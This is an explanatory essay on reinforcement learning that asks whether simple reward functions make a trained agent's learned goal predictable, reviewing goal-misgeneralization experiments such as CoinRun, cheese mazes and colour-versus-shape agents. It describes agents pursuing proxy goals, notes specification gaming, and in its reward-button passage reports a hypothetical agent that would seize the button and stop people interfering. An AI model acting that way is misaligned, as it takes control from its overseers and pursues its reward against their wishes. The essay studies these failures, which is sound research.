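# Does a simpler reward function make a trained agent's goals easier to predict?

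## How reward trains an agent, and what counts as its goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, a scoring rule scores its actions or their results, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers have trained game players and robots this way, and developers use it on language models. The designer chooses the scoring rule but does not directly choose the goal that the trained program pursues. Some writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, hope that a simple scoring rule would let designers predict that goal. To judge whether it would, we need to know what the score does during training and what it means for a trained program to have a goal.

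### The parts of the setup

CoinRun is a simple video game that researchers built to test how trained programs perform on new levels. A figure starts at the far left of a level and must get past lava and monsters to reach a single coin at the right-hand end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, use a version in which touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any reward.

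The *agent* is the program that controls the figure, and the *environment* is everything the agent acts on, which here means the level, the monsters and the game's physics. At each step the agent receives an observation (the picture on the screen) and outputs an action, such as a jump or a move to the right. An *episode* is one run through a level, which ends when the figure touches the coin, dies or runs out of time. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over the episode. The coin agent's return is 1 if the figure gets the coin and 0 otherwise.

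Many designers also discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, gives an example with a factor of 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the shorter route scores slightly better.

The *policy* is the agent's mapping from what it observes to what it does. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. For each observation, the coin agent's network assigns a probability to every available action, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities.

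The word "goal" already has a use in reinforcement learning that can mislead. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, a tutorial for newcomers, defines the agent's goal as maximizing its return. This describes the problem the training algorithm is supposed to solve. It doesn't establish whether the trained network steers toward return, coins or something else, which is a factual question about that network.

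### What the reward number does

The simplest training method is the policy gradient. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the program records every observation, action and reward. The algorithm then changes the parameters so that each action the agent took becomes more probable, in proportion to the return of the episode in which it took that action. For one episode the update is

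change in θ = α × R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

where θ stands for the parameters, α for a small step size and R(τ) for the return of the episode τ. The term π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to action aₜ on observation oₜ, and ∇ marks the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. The logarithm is there for a practical reason. It turns the slope of the expected return into an average that the algorithm can estimate from episodes the agent has played, without knowing the rules of the game.

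Suppose that at some spot the policy gives moving left and moving right a probability of 0.5 each, and that the algorithm directly adjusts the two raw scores behind those probabilities, with a step size of 0.1. The agent moves right and the episode ends at the coin, for a return of 1. One update for that action raises the probability of moving right from 0.50 to about 0.525. The reward multiplies the change to the scores, so a coin worth 10 would have raised the probability to about 0.73, while dying in the lava, with a return of 0, would have left it unchanged.

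In this form, the method gives credit to every action in a successful episode, including a pointless jump along the way. Over many episodes, the pushes for and against an irrelevant action cancel on average, but they add noise. To reduce it, practitioners count only the reward that came after an action and subtract a *baseline*, typically the expected return from that position. With a baseline, an episode that went worse than expected makes its actions less probable. REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this family, works this way, and PPO, a newer algorithm designed to keep each update small, builds on the same idea.

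In the sample code from OpenAI's tutorial, the network takes only the observation as input, and its output is used to choose an action. The game returns the reward after the action, and the program stores it in a list that later supplies the weights for the update, so the reward never passes through the network. After training, a developer could delete the reward function from the coin game and the agent would play exactly as before. The tutorial says that the agent "perceives a reward signal", but there "agent" must include the learning algorithm as well as the network.

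Designers can also build agents that receive reward as an input. *Reinforcement Learning* covers agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and need to receive each reward so they can update their payoff estimates. Ordinarily, though, the policy does not receive the reward, and this is the starting point for an argument that trained agents do not aim at reward.

### Agents with and without a model

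In reinforcement learning, a model is a function that predicts how the environment will respond to an action and what reward will follow. REINFORCE and PPO are *model-free* methods, which means they are neither given a model nor designed to learn one. PPO normally trains a *critic* alongside the policy. The critic is a network, or a second output of the policy network, that estimates the return to expect from the current state. It provides the baseline for the updates but doesn't choose actions, and a developer can discard it after training.

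Q-learning, another model-free method, relies more heavily on the estimate. Its network learns to estimate the return that would follow from each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

*Model-based* agents also look ahead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses PlaNet as an example. This agent learns to estimate the current state, and it learns models of how actions change the state and how much reward each state brings. At every step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and uses the total predicted reward of each sequence to refine its plan. Other planners also use a learned value function to estimate the expected reward beyond the last step of the plan.

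In the coin game, this means that a planner contains a separate, identifiable guess at what earns reward. That guess might be reaching the coin, or reaching the wall behind it. If it is the wall, a better model of the game's physics would only make the agent reach the wall more reliably. Ngo and colleagues make the general point that improving such an agent's predictions can worsen its failures when its reward model is wrong. A network trained with REINFORCE has no part that anyone could label in advance as its reward model. An argument that starts from the reward's role as a multiplier on updates fits that network well, but it fits the planner less well because the planner computes predicted reward before each move.

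However, "model-free" describes the training method, and a network trained without a model may still learn to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity and used them to predict where the agent would later move and which way it would push the boxes. When they altered these internal plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The study covers only one architecture and one game, which researchers use because it requires planning, but it shows that we can't conclude an agent doesn't look ahead just because it was trained without a model.

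### Why good behaviour in training does not show the goal

Suppose the coin agent now finishes nearly every training level, and the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent may have learned to head for coins, to head right, or to head for the wall. All three would produce the same moves and the same return, so the returns don't favor any of them. The coin, the wall and the right-hand end are *correlates of reward*, features that accompanied reward in training whether or not the reward function includes them. If training settles on one, the cause is the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

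*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of best policies under every condition that occurs in training. The paper proves that if the two objectives differ substantially under other conditions, and if the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong objective in new conditions. The second assumption is important because real training methods favor some of these agents over others, so the proof shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

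Some ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1 and 10 for the coin rank all outcomes the same way, so no experiment could distinguish an agent that maximizes one from an agent that maximizes the other, and there is no need to. The ambiguity between coin and wall matters because the two objectives require different moves in some levels.

The match in training doesn't have to be perfect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls situations "proxy-distinguishing" if the intended goal and a stand-in for it call for different behaviour, and explains that problems can arise even when training includes such situations, if they are rare. If the coin were somewhere other than the right-hand end in one training level out of a thousand, an agent that always ran to that end would lose at most a thousandth of its average return, so training would have little to correct.

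### Defining the learned goal

To find out what the agent has learned, a tester can put the coin in the middle of the level, leave the right-hand end empty, and watch where the figure goes. An agent's *learned goal* is what it competently steers toward, as shown by its choices when things that occurred together in training are separated. If the learned goal is something that correlated with reward but that the designer did not intend, such as the right-hand end, it is a *proxy goal*.

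The word "competently" excludes plain failure. An agent that falls into the lava as soon as a level looks unfamiliar has lost its skill, and the fall gives no evidence about where it was heading. Coin touches also have to be counted carefully, because an agent that runs right will touch many coins by accident. A test can only distinguish between goals that would produce different behavior in it. Moving the coin away from the wall distinguishes "get the coin" from "reach the end", but it takes another test to tell whether the agent heads right or heads for the wall.

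*Goal misgeneralization* is the name for staying competent *out of distribution*, meaning in situations unlike those met in training, while pursuing a goal the designer did not intend. Armstrong and colleagues define it with two reward functions. R is the true one, and R′ is some other. Let E be the set of training levels and E′ the set of changed levels, and write opt(R) for a policy that maximizes R. An agent with policy π misgeneralizes if there is an R′ such that

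in E: π ≈ opt(R′) ≈ opt(R)

in E′: π ≈ opt(R′), while opt(R′) and opt(R) differ

In the coin game, R gives a reward of 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and R′ gives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. The agent acts as a maximizer of R′ in both sets of levels, but a maximizer of R would act the same way only in training. This misgeneralization differs from *specification gaming*, in which an agent scores highly in a way the designer did not want, because an agent that has misgeneralized scores badly on the reward function that trained it.

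Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because for any policy there is a reward function that rewards exactly what that policy does. An agent that trained well and then walks into the lava in every changed level would count as pursuing an R′ that rewards walking into lava. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), in which trained agents mostly ran past the relocated coin to the end of the level, addresses this problem with a statistical comparison. It tests whether the agent's path is more probable if the agent pursues some goal from a given list or if it follows a fixed rule with no goal behind it. Misgeneralization then means that the goal explanation is more probable and the reward is low. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably walked to the target's old location was judged goal-directed with probability 0.9999, and a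 policy that got stuck when its starting point changed was judged goal-directed with probability 0.07.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the repair requires someone to list the candidate goals and say beforehand how likely each one is, and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments. They do not say how low a "low" reward must be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that falling short of the optimum is not enough to distinguish a harmful result from a disappointing one, and they propose the value attained with no agent as one baseline. Against that baseline, a coin agent that runs past the coin does no harm, since an empty level also earns 0.

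### What the behavioural definition leaves out

A definition based on choices doesn't describe what happens inside the network. A planner with an explicit reward model and a network that has only acquired a habit of moving right could behave identically in every level tested so far. They might still behave differently in a new level, for example one where the only route to the right-hand end begins with a long detour to the left. Ngo and colleagues use a stricter notion, an *internally represented goal*, which a policy has if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They consider it an open question to what extent model-free policies have such goals. The Sokoban agent shows that at least one model-free network makes and uses such predictions. For most trained agents, the only evidence is behavioural, and it supports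 claims about what the agent steers toward in the conditions tested more firmly than claims about why.

The definition also assigns the agent a single R′ across all the changed levels. But an agent might head for the coin when the way is clear and for the wall when monsters are near. Ngo and colleagues write that a policy may learn several goals, some intended and some not, which interact in complex ways in unfamiliar situations. The definition can always cover such an agent if R′ includes the conditions, with one clause for clear paths and another for monsters. But each added clause makes R′ more like a list of what the agent has already done, which is of little use for predicting what it will do in a level nobody has tried.

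## What the claim says and the premises it needs

Designers can't test an agent in every situation it might meet, so it would help if they could predict its learned goal from the reward function alone. This seems most feasible when the reward function is simple. No single author defends this claim in full, but several have argued for parts of it or asked questions that point toward it. They use "simple" and "predictable" in different senses, and evidence that supports the claim in one sense may be irrelevant in another.

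### What "simple" can describe

The most obvious measure of a reward function's simplicity is the length of its code. In *we need a field of reward function design* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning methods might carry over to AI, points out that reward functions are a tiny part of an agent's source code but have a massive influence on what the agent does. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learns to play board games. With a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, it gets better and better at winning. If someone swaps the signs, it gets better at losing. The two reward functions are equally short, so a designer can't judge from length alone whether a reward function is the right one.

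A description's length also depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a standard measure called Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. They note that anyone can invent a programming language in which a favoured answer is one character long and all its rivals are extremely long. Everyday English has a milder form of this problem. "Reward the agent when the human smiles" takes seven words because English speakers already know what humans and smiles are. To compute this reward from a camera image, a program would need a trained network with a great many parameters. A designer can keep the code short by having a person press a button, but that moves the complexity into the person, because the reward then depends on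 whatever amuses or annoys them, and none of that is in the code.

The size of the output can mislead in the same way. A developer who trains a model to write software might give a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. This reward is a single bit, but the tests may be thousands of lines long, and a mistake in any test changes which programs earn the reward.

A reward function can be fairly short and still have many terms. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes describes the human brain as having a reward function that penalizes pain, rewards a hungry person for eating, and has dozens of other terms. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he guesses that the part behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode. Hundreds of lines is very little compared with a large trained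 network, but each term adds something a person might come to want.

### Sparsity as a formal measure

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure a reward function's simplicity by counting how many transitions, or moves between states, have a nonzero reward. They work with small artificial worlds. In a world with N transitions, a reward function is a list of N numbers, and it is *sparse* if most of them are zero. To generate a sparse reward function, Xu and Rivera pick a number k, choose k transitions at random, give each a random reward between −1 and 1, and set the rest to zero. They then compute an optimal policy for that reward function.

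They use this to score how goal-directed a policy π is:

G(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | random choice)

The numerator is the probability of getting π by drawing a sparse reward function and solving for a best policy. The denominator is the probability of getting π by picking an action at random for each state. One test setting has ten states and four actions, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible policies. Random choice therefore produces any given policy about once in a million tries. If the sparse method produced a policy once in a thousand tries, that policy's score would be about 1,000. The score offers a way around the problem that every policy maximizes some reward function, because it gives little weight to reward functions that need a separate entry for everything the policy does.

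A reward function's sparsity does not determine how long its description is. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, train agents in mazes with a reward of +1 for reaching a particular object and −0.1 for every other step. Every step has a nonzero reward, so the function is as dense as possible, yet it fits on one line. By contrast, a reward for entering any of a thousand unrelated squares on a board of a million is very sparse, but writing it down requires listing the squares.

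Two reward functions can differ greatly in sparsity and still call for the same behaviour. A designer can choose any function Φ that scores states, for example by closeness to the coin, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) cites the known result that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the coin game, it would make the reward dense without changing the best way to play.

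### Simple for the learner

A network learns from its observations, without access to the reward function's code, so what it learns also depends on which features are easy to pick up. Michaud and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward in two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. In both games, the reward was 1 for scoring a point and 0 otherwise. The network's predictions depended most on the position of the ball in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest. They differed because Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later. These networks predicted reward and did not choose actions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about agents' goals. It does show that the same short rule can lead a network to rely on different features in different environments.

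The learned goal may itself be simple or complicated, and "simple" is especially ambiguous here. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that discussions of simplicity are often vague, and he separates three meanings. "Re-writing simplicity" is measured by the length of the program needed to write out what the network computes. "Parameter simplicity" is roughly how few of its parameters the network uses to do the job. "Trivial simplicity" just means having a higher probability to begin with. In this third sense, the claim that training favours simple goals is a tautology, because it means only that training favours the goals it was already likely to produce.

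Two different goals can be equally simple for the same network. In a comment on Byrnes's 2023 essay, the AI researcher Sam Marks imagines a model whose overseers reward it with a thumbs-up button. If the model has already learned a lot about the world, "the thumbs-up button was pressed" and "the human was happy" seem about equally simple for it. He concludes that it isn't obvious which one the model would come to value.

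Finally, a simple goal may require a complicated policy. The rules of chess, including what counts as winning, fit on a page or two, but good play is very hard to describe. Conversely, a complex environment may require only a simple policy. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, imagines an environment that outputs an unpredictable stream of ones and zeros and rewards the agent for repeating each one. The environment and the sequence of correct actions are both extremely complex, but the best policy is just to copy the input.

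Hernández-Orallo also proves that these quantities can't come apart without limit. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, μ for the environment and t for the number of steps, then

K(simplest best policy) ≤ K(μ) + K(t) + a constant

In the proof, the best policy is found by simulating the environment from its full description, trying every policy and keeping the best. The description plus a short search instruction is therefore also a description of the best policy. However, the reward function is only one part of μ, which also covers the rest of the environment, including its physics and any other agents. The bound also ignores computing time. For chess, the search would never finish in practice, so a trained chess network must work some other way, and the shortness of the rules is little help in working out how.

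### What "predictable" can mean

Suppose a developer trains ten coin agents that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting parameters and the other chance events of training. If all ten run to the right-hand end, the result is predictable in the sense that an eleventh would probably do the same. But a developer who expected them to chase coins would have discovered the mistake only by testing them. Consistency across seeds lets people extrapolate from agents they have tested, even if they don't understand why the agents turned out as they did.

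A forecast asks for more, because someone has to commit to an answer before the test. Brown and Young state the problem formally. They call a sequence of training stages a pipeline, and they look for a rule that takes a pipeline and returns the probabilities of what the agent will do in a maze with two objects: reach one, reach the other, or reach neither. They compare the forecast probabilities q with the observed frequencies p using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

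D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The score is zero when the forecast matches the observations and grows when the forecast gives too little probability to what happened. Suppose an agent reaches each of two objects in half of its episodes. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 50% for each scores 0, and a forecast of 90% and 10% scores 0.51. A forecast can therefore be perfect even when the agent has no settled preference. The same holds for a group of agents whose seeds lead them to different goals, if the forecaster gets the proportions right.

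People also call an agent unpredictable when it did not do what its designer wanted, but that is a separate matter from whether its goals can be predicted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the true reward function, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, from the proxy reward function that the agent optimizes in practice because the true one is too complex to write down exactly. The proxy can therefore differ from what the designer wants, and the goal the agent learns can differ from the proxy. Simplifying the proxy may reduce the second difference but increase the first, because a shorter rule leaves out more of what the designer cares about.

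In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes describes an agent whose goal he thinks is predictable but undesirable. The designer connects the reward function to a physical button, and the agent comes to want people to press it, much as a person comes to want an addictive drug. The designer can then offer to press the button in exchange for useful work. Byrnes calls this a terrible plan because a capable enough agent would try to seize the button and stop people from interfering with it.

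His forecast that the agent will want the button pressed could also be correct and still leave open most of the important questions about its behaviour. If the agent gained power, he writes, it might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons. He finds it hard to say which, because that depends on how the agent's learned values extend to situations outside its training.

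### Who has argued for what

Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, has asked why anyone would consider very complicated reward schemes when nobody knows what would result from a relatively simple one, such as a button that a person presses when they smile. His argument is about which schemes to study first, and it doesn't imply that the simple scheme has a predictable result. Turner himself said he did not know precisely what would go wrong with it.

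Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose make a more optimistic argument in their essay "AI is easy to control". They stress that human innate drives are relatively simple, and that most people nevertheless grow up reasonably kind. Byrnes, replying to them, is unsure what they conclude from this. His best guess is that they think the reward models used to train chatbots, which score answers according to human feedback, approximate those drives. On that reading, if the drives are simple, a large reward model should have no trouble capturing them.

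Byrnes rejects the comparison because such a reward model approximates the preferences of adults. An adult's sense of humour, for example, is very different from whatever innate mechanism produces laughter. He also objects that a simple solution is of no use to anyone who doesn't know what it is, and in his later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he still lists the code that would produce good social motives as an unsolved problem. Marks argues that if the brain's reward circuitry is simple, much of what makes people care about each other may come from their surroundings, such as having to deal with many others of similar ability. An AI trained in other surroundings would lack that influence even if its designers copied the circuitry exactly. So the human case suggests that a simple reward function can be part of a process with good results, but it gives little reason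 to think that anyone could predict those results from the reward function.

Michaud and colleagues offer a third line of support, that objectives are often simpler to understand than policies. They borrow an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. Michaud and colleagues expect this difference to grow, because agents will become more complex as they become more capable, while human objectives will stay about as complex as they are now. They add that human objectives are probably too complicated to write out by hand. The example shows that knowing an agent's goal is useful, but unlike the passenger, a designer who has just trained an agent still has to find out what its goal is.

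### The strong claim in seven premises

Together, these ideas suggest the strong claim that someone who knows a simple reward function can correctly forecast the trained agent's goal, and that making the reward function more complicated makes the forecast worse. This claim holds in general only if seven things are true.

1. **A simple reward singles out one goal.** Among the goals an agent could have, only one would earn full reward in training. In the coin game, that would mean that nothing except pursuing the coin scores as well.

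2. **If several goals fit, training picks the simplest.** "Simplest" has to mean something that a forecaster can measure beforehand, or the premise is trivially true in the way Carlsmith warns about. The forecaster also has to rank goals as the network does, and a goal that is short in English may be hard to extract from pixels.

3. **The pick is stable across seeds, learners and histories.** A change of random seed, network design or earlier training must not change the goal. Otherwise the same reward function would lead to different goals, and knowing the reward function would not be enough.

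4. **The result is one goal, not many.** An agent that pursues coins in some situations and walls in others has no single goal to forecast. Someone would also have to predict which motive takes over in each new situation.

5. **The goal concerns the rewarded thing, not reward itself.** An agent trained to make people happy should want happy people. If it wants a high score instead, it may act the same way until it finds another way to get one.

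6. **Instructions and other training data do not change it.** Developers train language models on huge amounts of text before they apply any reward, and they often give written instructions during reward training. The premise requires that the same reward produces the same goal whatever the model has read.

7. **Complicating the reward makes matters worse.** Without this, simplicity would deserve no credit, since complicated reward functions might lead to equally predictable goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives it some initial support. Designers often reward intermediate steps as well as the final aim, because this speeds up learning, and there are many recorded cases in which such rewards had unintended consequences.

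Some of these premises would make others unnecessary. If a simple reward left only one possible goal, it would not matter which goals training tends to prefer. Since pursuing coins and pursuing walls can earn the same return, the claim depends heavily on the premise that training picks the simplest candidate. Even if all seven premises were true, they would guarantee only a correct forecast of the agent's goal, and that goal could be one its designer finds appalling.

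### The weaker claim

A more modest claim is that simplicity helps a forecaster who also knows the environment, the learner and the training history. On this view, the same reward function can produce different goals in different circumstances, but with those circumstances fixed, a simple reward makes the goal easier to predict than a complicated one does.

Byrnes's button fits this version better than the strong one, because his prediction of the agent's goal depends on more than the reward function. The agent must plan with a model of the world, already understand that world well, see someone press the button, and experience the reward a few times. Any competing source of reward must be weaker or switched off. When a reader objected that drug addicts often want to be rid of their craving, Byrnes replied that this wish comes from their other drives, and that the designer should first remove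 such drives from the agent. He also describes a variant in which the agent never sees anyone press a button and the reward simply arrives after it sends a good email. He expects that agent to find sending good emails satisfying in itself. A person judges the work and gives the reward in both versions, and the prediction changes because of what the agent can see. Nobody has built either agent, so these predictions rest on a theory of how such a system would learn.

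Brown and Young's maze experiments are evidence that the circumstances matter. All their agents were rewarded for reaching one kind of object, yet they acquired different preferences. Shape influenced their later choices more than colour did, and when two training goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change the agent's final preference. A forecaster who knew only the final reward function would have missed this. But the rewards were all about equally simple, so the experiments can't show whether simplicity improved the forecasts. To test that, researchers would have to vary the reward's complexity while keeping the maze, the network and the training history the same.

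## Whether a simple reward singles out one goal

Researchers have tested the first premise, that only one goal would earn full reward in training, on agents with reward functions that are about as simple as possible. Most of these agents received a fixed reward for reaching one kind of object and nothing for anything else. The reward functions were also correct, so when an agent learned the wrong goal, the cause was not a mistake in the reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to make this point.

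### Coins, cheese, keys and chests

In the original experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on new levels where the coin was in a random place it could reach. The agent was still good at getting past monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

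The agent touches some coins by accident, which makes it hard to measure how much the coin influences its behavior. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 changed levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that cycled at random between three rightward moves. They think the agent's small advantage plausibly comes from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead stops. In one run they watched, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind the agent. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a policy for which the coin is invisible and found that their agent missed the coin less often, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

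Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the same reward function, varying only how often the coin was placed randomly in the training levels. Agents ran past the coin far less often when its position was random in just 2% of those levels, and the failure became rarer still as that percentage increased.

To find out whether the agent was heading right or heading for the end wall, Langosco and colleagues built levels where it could walk through that wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and across 950 images its estimates hardly changed when a coin was visible. The policy had learned to go right while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, even though they shared the layers that process the picture and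 had learned from the same rewards in the same levels.

In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, making the region larger for each agent, so running to the exact corner no longer guaranteed a reward. The agents got better at finding the cheese as the region grew, but they continued to rely on location until it was quite large. A mouse can do well in these levels by going to the right part of the maze first and then looking for the cheese, a strategy that fails only when the cheese is far away.

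In the third game, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth picking up. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests. Half the keys were now useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Collecting keys is necessary for getting the reward, unlike reaching the corner in the cheese maze. The reward function had no mistakes in it, but it didn't specify how scarce keys would be.

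### Apples, shields and trees

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) added games in which time has the role that location has in CoinRun. In Monster Gridworld, the agent gets +1 for each apple it collects and −1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which gives no reward but destroys the next monster that attacks. The best plan is to collect shields while there are monsters around and switch to apples once the monsters are gone.

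Shah and colleagues trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, which are so short that monsters are nearly always present. When they then let it play for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had disappeared and shields were no longer useful. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps correctly switched to apples. The two groups had the same reward function and the same kinds of objects on the board, but differed in whether their training episodes lasted long enough to include a stretch without monsters.

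Tree Gridworld has no separate test phase. The agent gets +1 for every tree it chops down, and new trees grow faster when more trees are standing. It learned to chop as fast as it could and wiped out the forest, although slower chopping would have earned more in the long run. "Chop quickly" and "maximize the number of trees chopped over time" lead to much the same behaviour when trees are plentiful, but the agent's chopping made them scarce, and the two goals then required different behaviour. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the paper, adds that the trees eventually came back and the agent recovered. It could not have recovered under a slightly different rule that kept an extinct forest extinct. Continued training therefore corrects a wrong goal only if the agent can still learn after its mistakes.

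We can't use these games to estimate how often simple rewards go wrong, because the researchers designed them to produce failures, and even that took effort. At first the agent in Monster Gridworld ran away from the monsters, so the researchers made the monsters faster. In other versions it moved more or less at random. They also tried many ideas that never produced a clear result. For example, a language model made up facts when it summarized essays, but this looked more like general oddness than the pursuit of a goal. One clear case is still enough to refute premise 1, which says that a simple reward leaves no second goal to learn.

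### A thousand agents with the same reward

In their remaining experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, not counting runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. This looks like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated the source of the preference and found a more complicated explanation.

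Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed that the agent often couldn't see the red line. The game shrinks each frame from 512 pixels across to 64, and in a sample of 100 levels this erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. In many of the original tests, then, the agent couldn't have chosen the line. They built a simpler five-by-five maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours. This cut the training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

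The first 100 agents all learned to find a yellow line and differed only in the random seed, which here also determined the levels they trained on. Each agent then played the same 1,000 test levels. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several showed no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents now went for the line, while others still went for the gem. Most got through the maze as well as before.

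The proposed explanation is that the agents respond to the red or green values in the image rather than to yellow itself. A computer image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore find the yellow line by watching either one. Suppose an agent has learned to watch the green grid. If the choice is between a red line and a yellow gem, the line doesn't show up, so the agent goes to the gem and appears to care about colour. If the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, both show up, but only the line has the shape it had in training, so the agent goes to the line and appears to care about shape. An agent that watches the red grid can't see the green line, so it goes to the gem. Both grids work equally well in training, so which one an agent learns to watch is arbitrary.

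To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and measured how strongly each one preferred a green line to a red line. This accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line, a substantial share but smaller than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about both shape and colour. The researchers also expected agents trained on a red line against black to agree with each other, because those agents had only one grid to use. Given a yellow line and a red gem, they instead divided about evenly, which has not yet been explained.

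Larger groups of agents turn up stranger exceptions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, which shows up in all three grids, and tested each agent on 11 different choices. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Each choice covered 1,000 levels, so this preference is unlikely to be a fluke of testing. The rate of "1 in 500" is much less certain, because one case among 512 agents is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, and because the researchers found this agent by searching the results for anything unusual. They list about ten other oddities, including an agent that did worse than random play when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

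These results also count against the part of premise 3 that concerns seeds. Langosco and colleagues reported that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds. The agents in the small maze mostly did too when the alternative to the gem was a red line, and differences in what they had learned showed only when the line was green. Agreement between seeds on one test is therefore weak evidence that the agents have the same goal. A preference for colour also doesn't carry over from one maze to another. Brown and Young gave the same simple reward to 298 agents and found that shape usually mattered more.

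### How rare the informative levels can be

If a few levels with a misplaced coin can change what an agent learns, it would be useful to know how many it takes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a formal answer to a related question, namely when misgeneralization is possible at all. Suppose a level's return always lies between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels in which the proxy goal and the true goal call for different behaviour, and let ε be how far below the best possible average return the trained agent may end up. Training is never perfect, so ε is usually above zero. The theorem covers the case in which

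α ≤ ε

It states that some policy then counts as good enough in training and yet pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every later level.

To prove this, consider a policy that always pursues the proxy. It loses nothing in the training levels where the two goals agree and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the permitted ε. Let β be the share of levels after training in which the two goals conflict, and suppose the policy loses more than C in each of these. Its average loss after training is then more than βC. For example, if 1% of training levels have misplaced cheese and training stops within 2% of the optimum, a mouse that always runs to the corner is close enough to the optimum. If the cheese is misplaced in 90% of later levels and the mouse loses more than 0.5 in each, its average loss is more than 0.45.

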